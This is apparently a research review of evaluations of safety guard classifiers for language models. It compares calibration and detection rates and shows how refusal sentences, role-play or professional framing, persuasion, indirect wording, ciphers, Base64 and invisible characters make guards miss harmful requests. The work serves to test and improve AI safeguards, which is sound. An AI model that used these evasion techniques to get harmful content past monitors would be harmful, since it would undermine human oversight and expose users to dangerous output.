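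Lek and colleagues also used NotInject, a set of benign prompts that contain words typical of prompt-injection attacks. The published percentages imply that there are 113 prompts with each number of these words. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 2 of the prompts with one such word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard's false alarms rose from 0 to 4 and WildGuard's from 1 to 3, but these counts are too small to be strong evidence. LLaDA-Guard flagged none, and neither did ShieldGemma, an ordinary verdict-predicting guard. These tests show that suspicious words can cause false alarms. Testing whether shortcuts also cause misses would require removing the familiar words from harmful requests while keeping the meaning.

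### Comparing the text under both labels

LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be under each label and bases its score on the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\Delta = \log p(x \mid c, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid c, \text{safe}), \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Here *x* is the text to judge and *c* is its context, which is the user's prompt when *x* is a response and empty when *x* is a prompt. The second formula follows from Bayes' rule if both labels are equally likely beforehand. If Δ is 2, the text is about 7.4 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", and the unsafe score is 0.88.

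The underlying model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. To estimate a log-likelihood, the guard hides a random 15% of the text, adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden words and scales the sum to the full length. By default, it averages over three random selections for each label. It therefore makes six estimates, while an ordinary guard needs one pass through the model, so Lek and colleagues warn that the method can require a lot of computation for systems with heavy traffic.

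They trained the guard on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's safety dataset. One part of the training objective rewards a Δ that favours the correct label, and a second part rewards a high probability for the text under that label. Without the second part, the guard could do well on the objective while giving the text a very low probability under both labels, as long as the probability was higher under the correct one.

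The same arithmetic can make the method confident about strange text. Suppose a garbled prompt has a log-likelihood of −900 under "safe" and −903 under "unsafe". The prompt is extremely improbable under both labels, but Δ is still −3, so the guard labels it "safe" with confidence 0.95. Comparing likelihoods draws evidence from the whole text, but does not by itself produce low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

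LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 guards compared, at 0.0875, while the largest Qwen3Guard had 0.1384. The table lists ECE in per cent for four of the guards.

| Dataset | LLaDA-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 4.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 16.0 | 7.1 | 20.6 | 26.9 |
| XSTest prompts | 5.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 4.8 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
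| BeaverTails responses | 14.2 | 26.6 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| XSTest responses | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| PHTest, harmless prompts only | 15.1 | 7.5 | 23.8 | 23.5 |
| Average | 8.8 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 |

LLaDA-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3 is less than one percentage point. It was the best of all 13 guards on only one of the seven datasets, the XSTest responses, and its average is good because it had few very bad results. Llama Guard 3 was trained in the usual way, to predict a verdict, so this kind of training does not necessarily make calibration much worse.

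Lek and colleagues also plotted each guard's overconfident error rate, the share of inputs it gets wrong with confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard is low on both this rate and ECE, while Qwen3Guard is substantially higher on both. They do not publish the rates, but their Brier scores set an upper limit. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the unsafe score and the true label, counted as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Each overconfident error adds more than 0.81 (0.9 squared) to the sum of squared differences, so the overconfident error rate must be below the Brier score divided by 0.81. Averaged over the seven datasets, the rate is below 10.4% for LLaDA-Guard, 12.1% for Llama Guard 3 and 13.9% for the largest Qwen3Guard, and it may be much lower for each.

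To test whether the new scoring method was responsible for the good results, the team had the same trained model predict the verdict word directly. On five datasets, the likelihood comparison beat direct prediction by 4.1 points in average F1 and 2.8 points in area under the precision-recall curve. But the model was trained for the comparison and not for direct verdicts, which puts direct prediction at a disadvantage. Training a second copy to predict verdicts would be a fairer test. The team also reports no ECE for direct prediction, so the better calibration could come from the base model or the training data.

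Lek and colleagues say their benchmarks include some jailbreaks, but they report no separate results for them. They caution that better calibration on these datasets does not guarantee robustness to jailbreaks tailored to the guard.

### Refusals that make harmful answers look safe

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of a shortcut that causes misses, in guards that judge responses. Developers often collect harmless answers to harmful prompts from models that refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training set of the GuardReasoner guard family, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard can therefore do well in training by treating the wording of a refusal as proof that the response is safe.

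A response can include a refusal and still give dangerous information. The team added a short refusal sentence to harmful responses without changing anything else. As a control, they added neutral sentences, such as a fact about Paris. The table covers 282 harmful responses from WildGuardMix's test set, with the extra sentence at the start. The last two columns give the share of all 282 that a guard originally flagged but then passed with at least one of three refusal sentences or at least one of three neutral ones, respectively.

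| Guard | Training data | Flagged originally (%) | Lost after a refusal sentence (%) | Lost after a neutral sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
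| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | Aegis 2.0 | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

For more than half of the harmful responses that WildGuard had caught, adding at least one of the refusal sentences made it miss the response. Neutral sentences had almost no effect, so the refusal caused the misses, not extra text alone. A fragment of a refusal changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, while the complete sentence changed 21.4%. The effect persisted with the refusal in other positions and on other datasets, and it was generally stronger in the smaller guards of a family. In the worst case on the Aegis 2.0 test set, the smallest Llama Guard 3 had originally flagged 48.7% of harmful responses and lost 39.1 percentage points of these when the refusal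 was added.

The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 hardly reacted more to refusals than to neutral sentences. That dataset includes 5,200 additional safe responses that offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject, so its safe answers are not all refusals. This result is consistent with the training-data explanation, but the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. Retraining one guard on a more varied version of its own data would test the explanation better.

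When a refusal sentence led guards to pass a harmful response, they often did not change their answer on whether the assistant had refused, which some guards give as a separate verdict. When such a sentence changed WildGuard's harmfulness verdict, its refusal verdict also changed in 62% of cases, compared with only 19% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Many of these errors therefore do not seem to come from mistaking the whole response for a refusal.

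General language models have a similar weakness when they act as safety evaluators. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of responses, reasoning that models usually apologise when they refuse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports their finding that such surface features could shift an evaluator's safety preferences by up to 98%.

A guard that scores the whole text might still take this shortcut. LLaDA-Guard was trained partly on WildGuardMix, where every refusal of a harmful prompt is labeled safe. If it assigns a refusal sentence 1,000 times as much probability under "safe" as under "unsafe", that sentence alone lowers Δ by 6.9, which could outweigh the evidence from the harmful part of the response. Lek and colleagues did not test their guard on responses that combine a refusal with harmful content.

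Feng, Zang and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining by switching off the parts of each guard that contributed most to it. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful responses lost fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 on unmodified responses hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from the guards flagging more responses of every kind. For example, the larger Llama Guard 3 caught 77.3% of harmful responses after the change, up from 62.4%, but the share of its flags that were correct, inferred from its F1 and recall, fell from about 83% to 71%.

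The team recorded only verdicts. A response whose unsafe score fell from 0.51 to 0.49 counts the same in their results as one whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.01, although a slightly lower threshold would flag only the first.

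## Role-play and professional framing: ten guard models on unpublished prompts

Putting a harmful request in a story, role-play or professional setting disguises it but, unlike a cipher, leaves it in ordinary language. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, including 145 prompts newly written for the study.

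The other 1,300 prompts come from public sources. Of these, 100 are plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark similar to HarmBench, and 700 are jailbreak prompts from two collections, one of them drawn from real-world use in 2022 and 2023. The remaining 500 are benign. (The published list of sources adds up to 600 benign prompts, but the counts by category, which give 500, match the stated total.) Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are labelled harmful. Research framing accounts for 47 of them and business framing for 28.

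Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark results may be misleading, possibly because the guards' training data contained the public prompts.

### Detection by category

The table combines the results of all guards for the main categories of harmful prompts.

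| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Caught (%) | Passed as safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, plain requests | 100 | 72.2 to 91.1, depending on topic | 7.8 to 24.4 |
| Jailbreak techniques, public collection | 299 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| In-the-wild jailbreaks, public collection | 401 | 43.1 | 45.9 |
| New: research framing | 47 | 23.4 | 73.8 |
| New: social engineering | 10 | 15.6 | 82.2 |
| New: multi-step scenarios | 10 | 15.6 | 81.1 |
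| New: edge cases of policy | 10 | 11.1 | 87.8 |
| New: business framing | 28 | 3.2 | 87.3 |

The last two columns do not add up to 100%, presumably because some outputs contained no readable verdict and counted as errors. The percentages fit nine guards instead of ten. Nine guards would give 252 verdicts on the 28 business prompts, and only eight of those were "unsafe". Seven of the eight came from the smallest Llama Guard 3, and the other eight guards together produced one.

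Role-play has no category of its own, but Young found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong, and describes them as mostly role-play jailbreaks and research-framed requests. At least 146 of them must come from the public sources, since only 145 prompts are new. Many guards therefore still got publicly available role-play prompts wrong.

### The gap without the benign prompts

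The public set is 38% benign and the new set only 7%, so a guard that called every prompt safe would lose 31 points of accuracy on the new set without handling new attacks any worse. Young also reports each guard's accuracy on harmful and benign prompts separately, which is enough to estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set. The only unknown is how many of the ten new benign prompts each guard got right, so the estimates below are given as ranges.

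| Guard | Published accuracy gap (points) | Public harmful prompts caught (%) | New harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard | 45.6 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 40.6 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 38.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
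| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51 | 46–53 |

For the larger Llama Guard 3, the 26-point gap nearly disappears. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its accuracy was higher on the public set mainly because it rarely flags benign prompts. Qwen3Guard's gap remains above 50 points, far more than Young's sampling error of about 8 points for the new set.

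These figures also show that guards differ widely on public jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard caught at least 88% of the 700 jailbreaks, even if it also caught all 100 plain requests. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught at most about a quarter.

### Contamination and other explanations

Contamination means that a guard's training data included the test prompts or close copies of them. It could explain Qwen3Guard's results, since the public prompts were online long before the test. But the new, unpublished prompts are also of a different type. Most of the public harmful prompts are jailbreaks, many with personas or instructions to ignore the rules, while most of the new ones are short questions with a professional reason attached. A guard could have learned to recognise jailbreaks without having seen these particular ones, and still miss the professional questions. Young acknowledges that the gap could reflect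 a change in the type of input or overfitting to certain styles of prompt. Unpublished role-play jailbreaks would test contamination better.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The prompts that a guard is supposed to refuse include one asking which household chemicals should never be mixed, one asking how an organisation would detect and mitigate a disinformation campaign, and one in which a bereaved customer asks for a late refund. Young reports very high agreement between annotators, but a guard's own policy may well allow these prompts. The study would then count a correct, confident "safe" verdict as a miss. The same applies to a prompt that tells a chatbot to become an unrestricted persona but asks for nothing harmful.

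*GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a classifier of the same name, reports similar problems in its error analysis. The classifier missed some fictional narratives and role-play personas, and long, sophisticated stories seemed to dilute the signs of harm. But many of its other apparent misses had questionable labels. One benchmark prompt labelled harmful used the phrase "wipe out the competition", and another asked for the personal data of Frodo Baggins.

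Young did not record token probabilities, so the results don't show how confident the guards were in their misses. Each guard generated up to 128 tokens, and a set of rules turned the text into a verdict.

The parsing also complicates the result for Granite Guardian 3.2-5B, which had the smallest gap. It flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and, according to Young, explicitly allowed only 12.5%, which leaves about 38% on which it apparently gave no readable verdict. In 11.1% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in one case writing the fake news article the user asked for. Nemotron did the same in 13.6% of its responses. Renormalising the score over the two label words would hide this failure.

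A guard may also have low accuracy because the instruction template doesn't suit it. Young tried seven instruction templates on five of the guards, and ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, so an unsuitable template is unlikely to explain its drop on the new prompts.

The guards also had very different false-alarm rates. The smallest Llama Guard 3 caught far more harmful prompts than the larger version, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of benign prompts, compared with 3% for the larger version. Accuracy at each guard's default setting therefore cannot show which guard ranks framed requests better.

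### Persuasion and surface rewording at the same false-alarm rate

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) compared classifiers at equal false-alarm rates. The paper is mainly about latent harm monitors, which read a chat model's internal activations while it processes a prompt and could in principle detect harm in a request the model is about to answer. The team built 38 versions of the monitor for each of 15 chat models and compared them with each model's own refusals and with Llama Guard 3.

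The main test set contains 2,248 reworded prompts:

- 662 harmful requests with surface changes, such as slang, dialect, technical terms or misspellings
- 750 harmful requests inside an argument that makes them seem legitimate
- 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks
- 236 harmless requests with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal

For each chat model, the researchers set a monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the model refused. For the median model, this was 4.5% of the benign prompts, or about 24. They then counted how many harmful prompts the monitor caught.

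The chat models refused 64.8% of harmful requests with surface rewording (unusual spelling or vocabulary) but only 4.7% of those with persuasion framing (a persuasive reason for the request). Most monitors that read the activations at the end of the user's request caught more of the persuasion requests than the models refused, up to 26%. Most caught fewer of the reworded requests than the models refused, between 30% and 62%. These monitors therefore caught far fewer harmful requests with persuasion framing than with surface rewording.

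Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so the low refusal rate does not mean that the models gave harmful help in the other 95% of cases. In a sample of replies from three models, only 13 of 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

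### Why harmless jailbreak-style prompts set off a probe

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. When they set its threshold using only the alarming but harmless prompts, it caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did. But at the same threshold, it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, while the chat models refused about 4% of them.

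The cause was the probe's training data. Many of its harmless examples came from benchmarks of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The probe learned to give such requests low scores, so even a low threshold produced few false alarms on them. It had not learned to do the same for harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which often scored above the threshold. One such prompt asked about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, framed as part of a system upgrade for a "privileged AI".

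Suppose almost all the alarming prompts score below 0.1 and most of the jailbreak-style ones score around 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 then gives few false alarms on the first group and many on the second. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms on the second group would miss more harmful prompts. When the researchers set the threshold on jailbreak-style harmless prompts instead, the probe caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did.

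Framing can therefore raise the scores of harmless requests as well as lower those of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 shows this too. With its threshold set to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged 37% of the reworded harmless ones. (These include the prompts with alarming words, so jailbreak framing is only part of the cause.)

The effect can also differ between chat models. Latent Guard, an existing monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Mishra and colleagues tested it at its published threshold on the 600 jailbreak-style prompts. With Qwen3-32B's activations, it missed 80% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. With Gemma-3-12B's, it missed 11% and flagged 79%. The two error rates totaled 78% to 96% for every chat model, where random flagging would give 100%. A different threshold would mostly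 trade one kind of error for the other.

Llama Guard 3 did better on these prompts, with 43% of the harmful ones missed and 7% of the harmless ones flagged.

### The same request with and without a frame

The closest paired measurement of a guard's scores also comes from Mishra and colleagues. They used the probabilities of Llama Guard 3's two verdict words, which summed to at least 99.8% on every prompt, so they avoided the problem of missing verdicts in Young's test.

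Of the requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% after persuasion framing. Yet its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful requests above ordinary harmless ones, fell by at most 0.03 for any kind of rewording. The framed requests thus mostly scored too low to be flagged but still higher than ordinary harmless prompts.

The missed requests may have scored far below 0.5. If ordinary benign prompts score 0.001, a framed request at 0.02 still ranks above them, although the guard calls it safe with confidence 0.98. The study gives AUROC values and flag rates but not the average scores before and after framing, so we can't tell how many of the misses were confident. The results also depend on which benign prompts are used for comparison. Against the reworded benign prompts, at the median refusal rate of 4.5%, Llama Guard 3 caught only 39.5% of all the reworded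 harmful requests.

Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for a yes/no question, was less affected, but persuasion framing still reversed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in plain form. Its AUROC on the reworded set was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard 3.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) varied the wording of 647 harmful requests without adding a persona or a story. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, with the indirect one implying the aim instead of stating it. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same across versions. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from real conversations and kept it fixed.

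| Guard | Flagged: indirect (%) | Flagged: direct (%) | Flagged: blunt (%) | AUROC: indirect | AUROC: blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15 | 77 | 94 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40 | 89 | 99 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59 | 74 | 76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Llama Guard 3's ranking got much worse here, with an AUROC of only 0.70 for the indirect requests, whereas Mishra and colleagues found a fall of at most 0.03. The results may differ partly because the two studies used different benign prompts. Another likely reason is that persuasion framing adds a justification around the request, while indirect wording removes the explicit statement of what the person wants.

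WildGuard's scores changed less. It still ranked the indirect requests well, with an AUROC of 0.96, but missed 46% of them at the 1% threshold.

Karne also measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions of each request. Among indirect requests that the protected chat model had answered, adding this difference to the activations, without changing the text, raised the share that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated from harmless requests alone had nearly the same effect. This is good evidence that the guard treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, much as WildGuard treats a refusal sentence as a sign of safety.

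A professional frame can also affect how guards classify responses. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence to each of 300 harmful responses that presented the text as material for an accredited university course. Llama Guard 4 had correctly flagged 277 of the responses, and the added sentence made it pass 34 of those, or 12.3%. The sentence changed the verdict most often for privacy and disinformation, at about a third of responses each, and never for malware. The verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b hardly changed with any of the added texts, so not all guards share this weakness.

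Nearly all of Llama Guard 4's errors recurred in three repeated tests, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the guard does not waver. But the repeats do not measure its confidence, because the tests used temperature 0, which always selects the most likely word. At that setting, a response with an unsafe score of 0.49 would pass every time, just like one with a score of 0.01.

None of these studies reports a guard's scores for the same request with and without a role-play frame. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, made that comparison for chat models. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and form, and added a persona, a scenario and closing instructions in all eight combinations. When role-play made a model stop refusing, its activations still clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests at the request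 itself, but the distinction weakened where the answer begins. Reversing the effect of role-play on the activations there restored refusals, so the weakening was at least part of the cause.

Guard models also process a request before producing a verdict, and many are retrained chat models. A role-play frame could weaken the signal in the same way just before the guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", but Chowdhury and colleagues did not test any guards.

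## Ciphers and other encodings: the TRACE benchmark

A guard has to decode an encoded request before it can judge it, which isn't necessary with a role-play or professional frame. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested 18 guards on encoded prompts and other attacks. It covers prompts, final responses and reasoning traces (the working that some models write out before they answer).

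### Building and labelling the benchmark

The harmful prompts come from S-Eval, a benchmark that rewrites harmful requests using ten attack strategies. The harmless ones come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and gave them to four small reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a copy of each edited to stop it refusing. After discarding incomplete outputs, they had 5,000 triples of a prompt, a trace and a response.

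Three larger models labelled each part of a triple as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. Each model also had to quote a passage supporting its label, and humans chose the label if no quotation from the majority matched the text. Overall, 57% of prompts, 46% of traces and 45% of responses were labelled unsafe. Human annotators relabelled 1,000 triples and mostly agreed with the benchmark's labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.84).

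The guards' average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 66.3% on traces and 70.5% on responses. Wu and colleagues give exact error rates for only two guards. PolyGuard-8B, a multilingual guard, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, from Alibaba, missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of safe ones. For responses, its rates were 10.6% and 14.8%. A chart of the other guards' errors shows that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 mainly raised false alarms, while WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and the larger Llama Guard 3 mainly missed unsafe content.

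### F1 on encoded prompts

Encoding lowered F1 more than any other attack strategy at all three stages. In this strategy, the attacker encodes a request with a scheme such as the Caesar cipher or Base64 and tells the model to decode and answer it. The table compares the encoded triples with the whole benchmark because the results for the other nine strategies appear only in a chart. All figures are F1 in per cent.

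| Guard | Prompts: all | Prompts: encoded | Traces: all | Traces: encoded | Responses: all | Responses: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 1.9 | 66.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 8.6 | 62.9 | 15.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 48.4 | 84.3 | 38.9 | 86.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.5 | 47.5 | 63.7 | 54.7 | 63.4 | 41.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 47.3 | 59.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 40.1 |
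| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 43.5 | 75.7 | 3.7 | 83.6 | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 87.0 | 15.2 | 79.6 | 3.7 | 81.4 | 8.1 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 4.6 | 82.6 | 15.3 | 84.2 | 29.9 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 22.7 | 69.9 | 2.9 |
| Octopus | 82.6 | 0.0 | 80.1 | 1.9 | 82.5 | 18.4 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 27.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 70.5 | 20.1 |

The higher scores in the encoded columns are less impressive than they look. The two sizes of ShieldGemma have identical F1 scores on encoded text at every stage and in both languages, which strongly suggests that both flagged everything. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to the unsafe share *p*, so

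$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad p = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

ShieldGemma's score of 47.3% on prompts gives *p* = 0.31. The whole-number counts that fit all its scores are 271 encoded triples, 84 unsafe prompts, 104 unsafe traces and 68 unsafe responses.

Flagging everything therefore scores 47.3% on encoded prompts. Llama Guard 2 beats that by less than 0.2 points, and only Llama Guard 3 8B beats it by more than three points. On encoded traces, no guard does better than flagging everything. WildGuard, Octopus and the original Llama Guard caught none of the 84 unsafe prompts, although Octopus's training data came from S-Eval itself.

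The labels are doubtful too. S-Eval's attack prompts all start from harmful requests, so nearly all of the encoded prompts should be unsafe, but only 31% of them are labelled unsafe. The labelling models may have failed to decode the rest. If so, guards were scored as correct for passing those prompts and as raising a false alarm for flagging them. The good agreement with human annotators is weak evidence that the encoded prompts were labelled correctly, since only about 54 of the 1,000 relabelled triples would have been encoded.

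### Traces and responses

A guard might be expected to do better on the output, because a protected model that decodes a request may discuss it in plain words. The opposite happened for several guards. F1 limits how many unsafe items a guard can have caught, even if it also flagged every safe one:

$$\text{caught} \;\le\; \frac{271\,F_1}{2-F_1}$$

Llama Guard 3 8B therefore caught at most 2 of the 104 unsafe traces and at most 3 of the 68 unsafe responses. Qwen3Guard 8B caught at most 5 of the 104 traces. The classifiers thus fail on outputs as well as inputs. Llama Guard did better on the whole benchmark, where its F1 of 63.1% on traces means that it caught at least 46% of the unsafe ones.

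It is less clear why the guards failed on the output. They judged each trace and response together with its prompt, so their input still included the encoded text. The protected models were small and may often have failed to decode the request, in which case the output would contain little harm in plain language. But the encoded triples contain more unsafe traces than unsafe prompts, while the benchmark as a whole contains fewer, so some traces probably did reveal what the encoding had hidden. Wu and colleagues do not separate outputs in which the model decoded the request from the rest. Running the guards only on outputs with a decoded request, with the prompt removed, would show whether the encoded prompt causes the misses.

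### Whether the guard can decode the text

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. They applied 19 reversible changes to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and to 100 harmless requests on the same topics. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each guard flagged.

| Kind of change | Number of changes | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
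|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and character codes | 12 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Changes of order | 2 | 0 and 65 | 0 and 73 |
| Look-alike, decorated or invisible characters | 5 | 0 to 92 | 0 to 75 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 each flagged at most two requests in any cipher or character code. Changes that leave the words largely intact had much less effect on average, but neither guard flagged any requests under one of them. Under another, WildGuard flagged none and Llama Guard 3 flagged 85.

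The guards' answer format prevents them from writing out decoded text, so the team asked their base models to write out the original text instead. Llama-3.1-8B, the base of Llama Guard 3, could not decode any text under 12 of the 19 changes, and WildGuard's base could not decode any under 14. Using these results to judge what the guards could read assumes that safety training did not teach them to decode.

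Larger models can decode some of these texts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested jailbreaks on several chat models but dropped Llama-3.1-8B from one encoding test because that model couldn't decode the prompts. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 stayed in the test, and about a fifth of their responses were at least moderately harmful. An eight-billion-parameter guard protecting such a model could miss a request that the model understands. However, none of the chat models could decode a simple letter-substitution cipher, and a model is unlikely to give a harmful answer to a request it can't read.

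Llama Guard 3's F1 of 55% on TRACE's encoded prompts seems to conflict with its near-total failure on ciphers here. One likely reason for the higher score is that TRACE's encoding category includes a scheme that leaves ordinary English letters unchanged, so the guard could read those prompts without decoding them.

Guards also miss some requests even though their activations contain information about the harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each guard's activations for plain requests and then applied it to the altered ones. With one kind of invisible character, the probe detected harm in 8 of 100 harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 passed, and in 7 that WildGuard passed. This doesn't show that the guards could have used the information for their verdicts. The probe was unreliable for ciphers. In an early analysis, it flagged 77% of requests in one cipher as harmful while Llama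 Guard 3 blocked none, but the guard's base model could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably responding to surface features.

Zhang and colleagues say that DecipherGuard, a 2025 system, fixes much of the problem by decoding prompts before classifying them. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that no filter much faster than the model it protects can catch every disguised prompt, if certain cryptographic time-lock puzzles are secure.

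### The missing scores

Zhang and colleagues read each verdict in TRACE from the logits of the two label words, which are enough to calculate the unsafe score, but they published only the share of requests flagged. We found no unsafe scores for encoded harmful prompts in other published work, so we don't know how confident the classifiers were when they missed these prompts. WildGuard could have given the prompts it missed scores near 0.005, which is what it gives a blank prompt, or scores just under 0.5.

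Guards give different verdicts on text they cannot read. WildGuard let through every harmful request written in cipher, while ShieldGemma apparently flagged every encoded prompt in TRACE. Chat models also vary. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), one model refused 98 of 100 encoded harmful requests and 99 of 100 encoded harmless ones, while another refused 88 of the harmful requests and 33 of the harmless ones.

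If a guard cannot decode a text, it has little basis for scoring harmful requests above harmless ones in the same code. It may still do slightly better than chance if its scores rise with length. In JailbreakBench, harmful requests average 86 characters and harmless ones 74, and ranking by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.65. If encoded text scores above ordinary prompts, an operator could perhaps set a threshold that blocks nearly all of it, but this would also block harmless encoded text.

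### Confidence in low-resource languages

More is known about scores on text in low-resource languages, which have little training data. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each possible answer to a question. They are not dedicated guards, but some of the questions are about whether a text is harmful or toxic. Each item appears in English and in other languages, so the team could compare accuracy and confidence on the same content.

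| Safety dataset | Accuracy in English (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX, toxicity | 56.6 | −6.1 | −1.3 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, harmful requests | 90.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| MultiJail, harmful requests | 84.0 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, harmful requests | 89.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 |

Across the safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points outside English and confidence by only 1.3. The mismatch was largest in Swahili, where accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence by 3 to 4. If the whole fall in confidence came from answers that were right in English and wrong in Swahili, those answers would have lost about 23 points each, so one that started at 0.95 would still be at 0.72. Many of the new errors therefore probably had confidence well above 0.5, though not necessarily above 0.9. Much of the Swahili loss came from the toxicity set, on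 which the models were not very accurate even in English.

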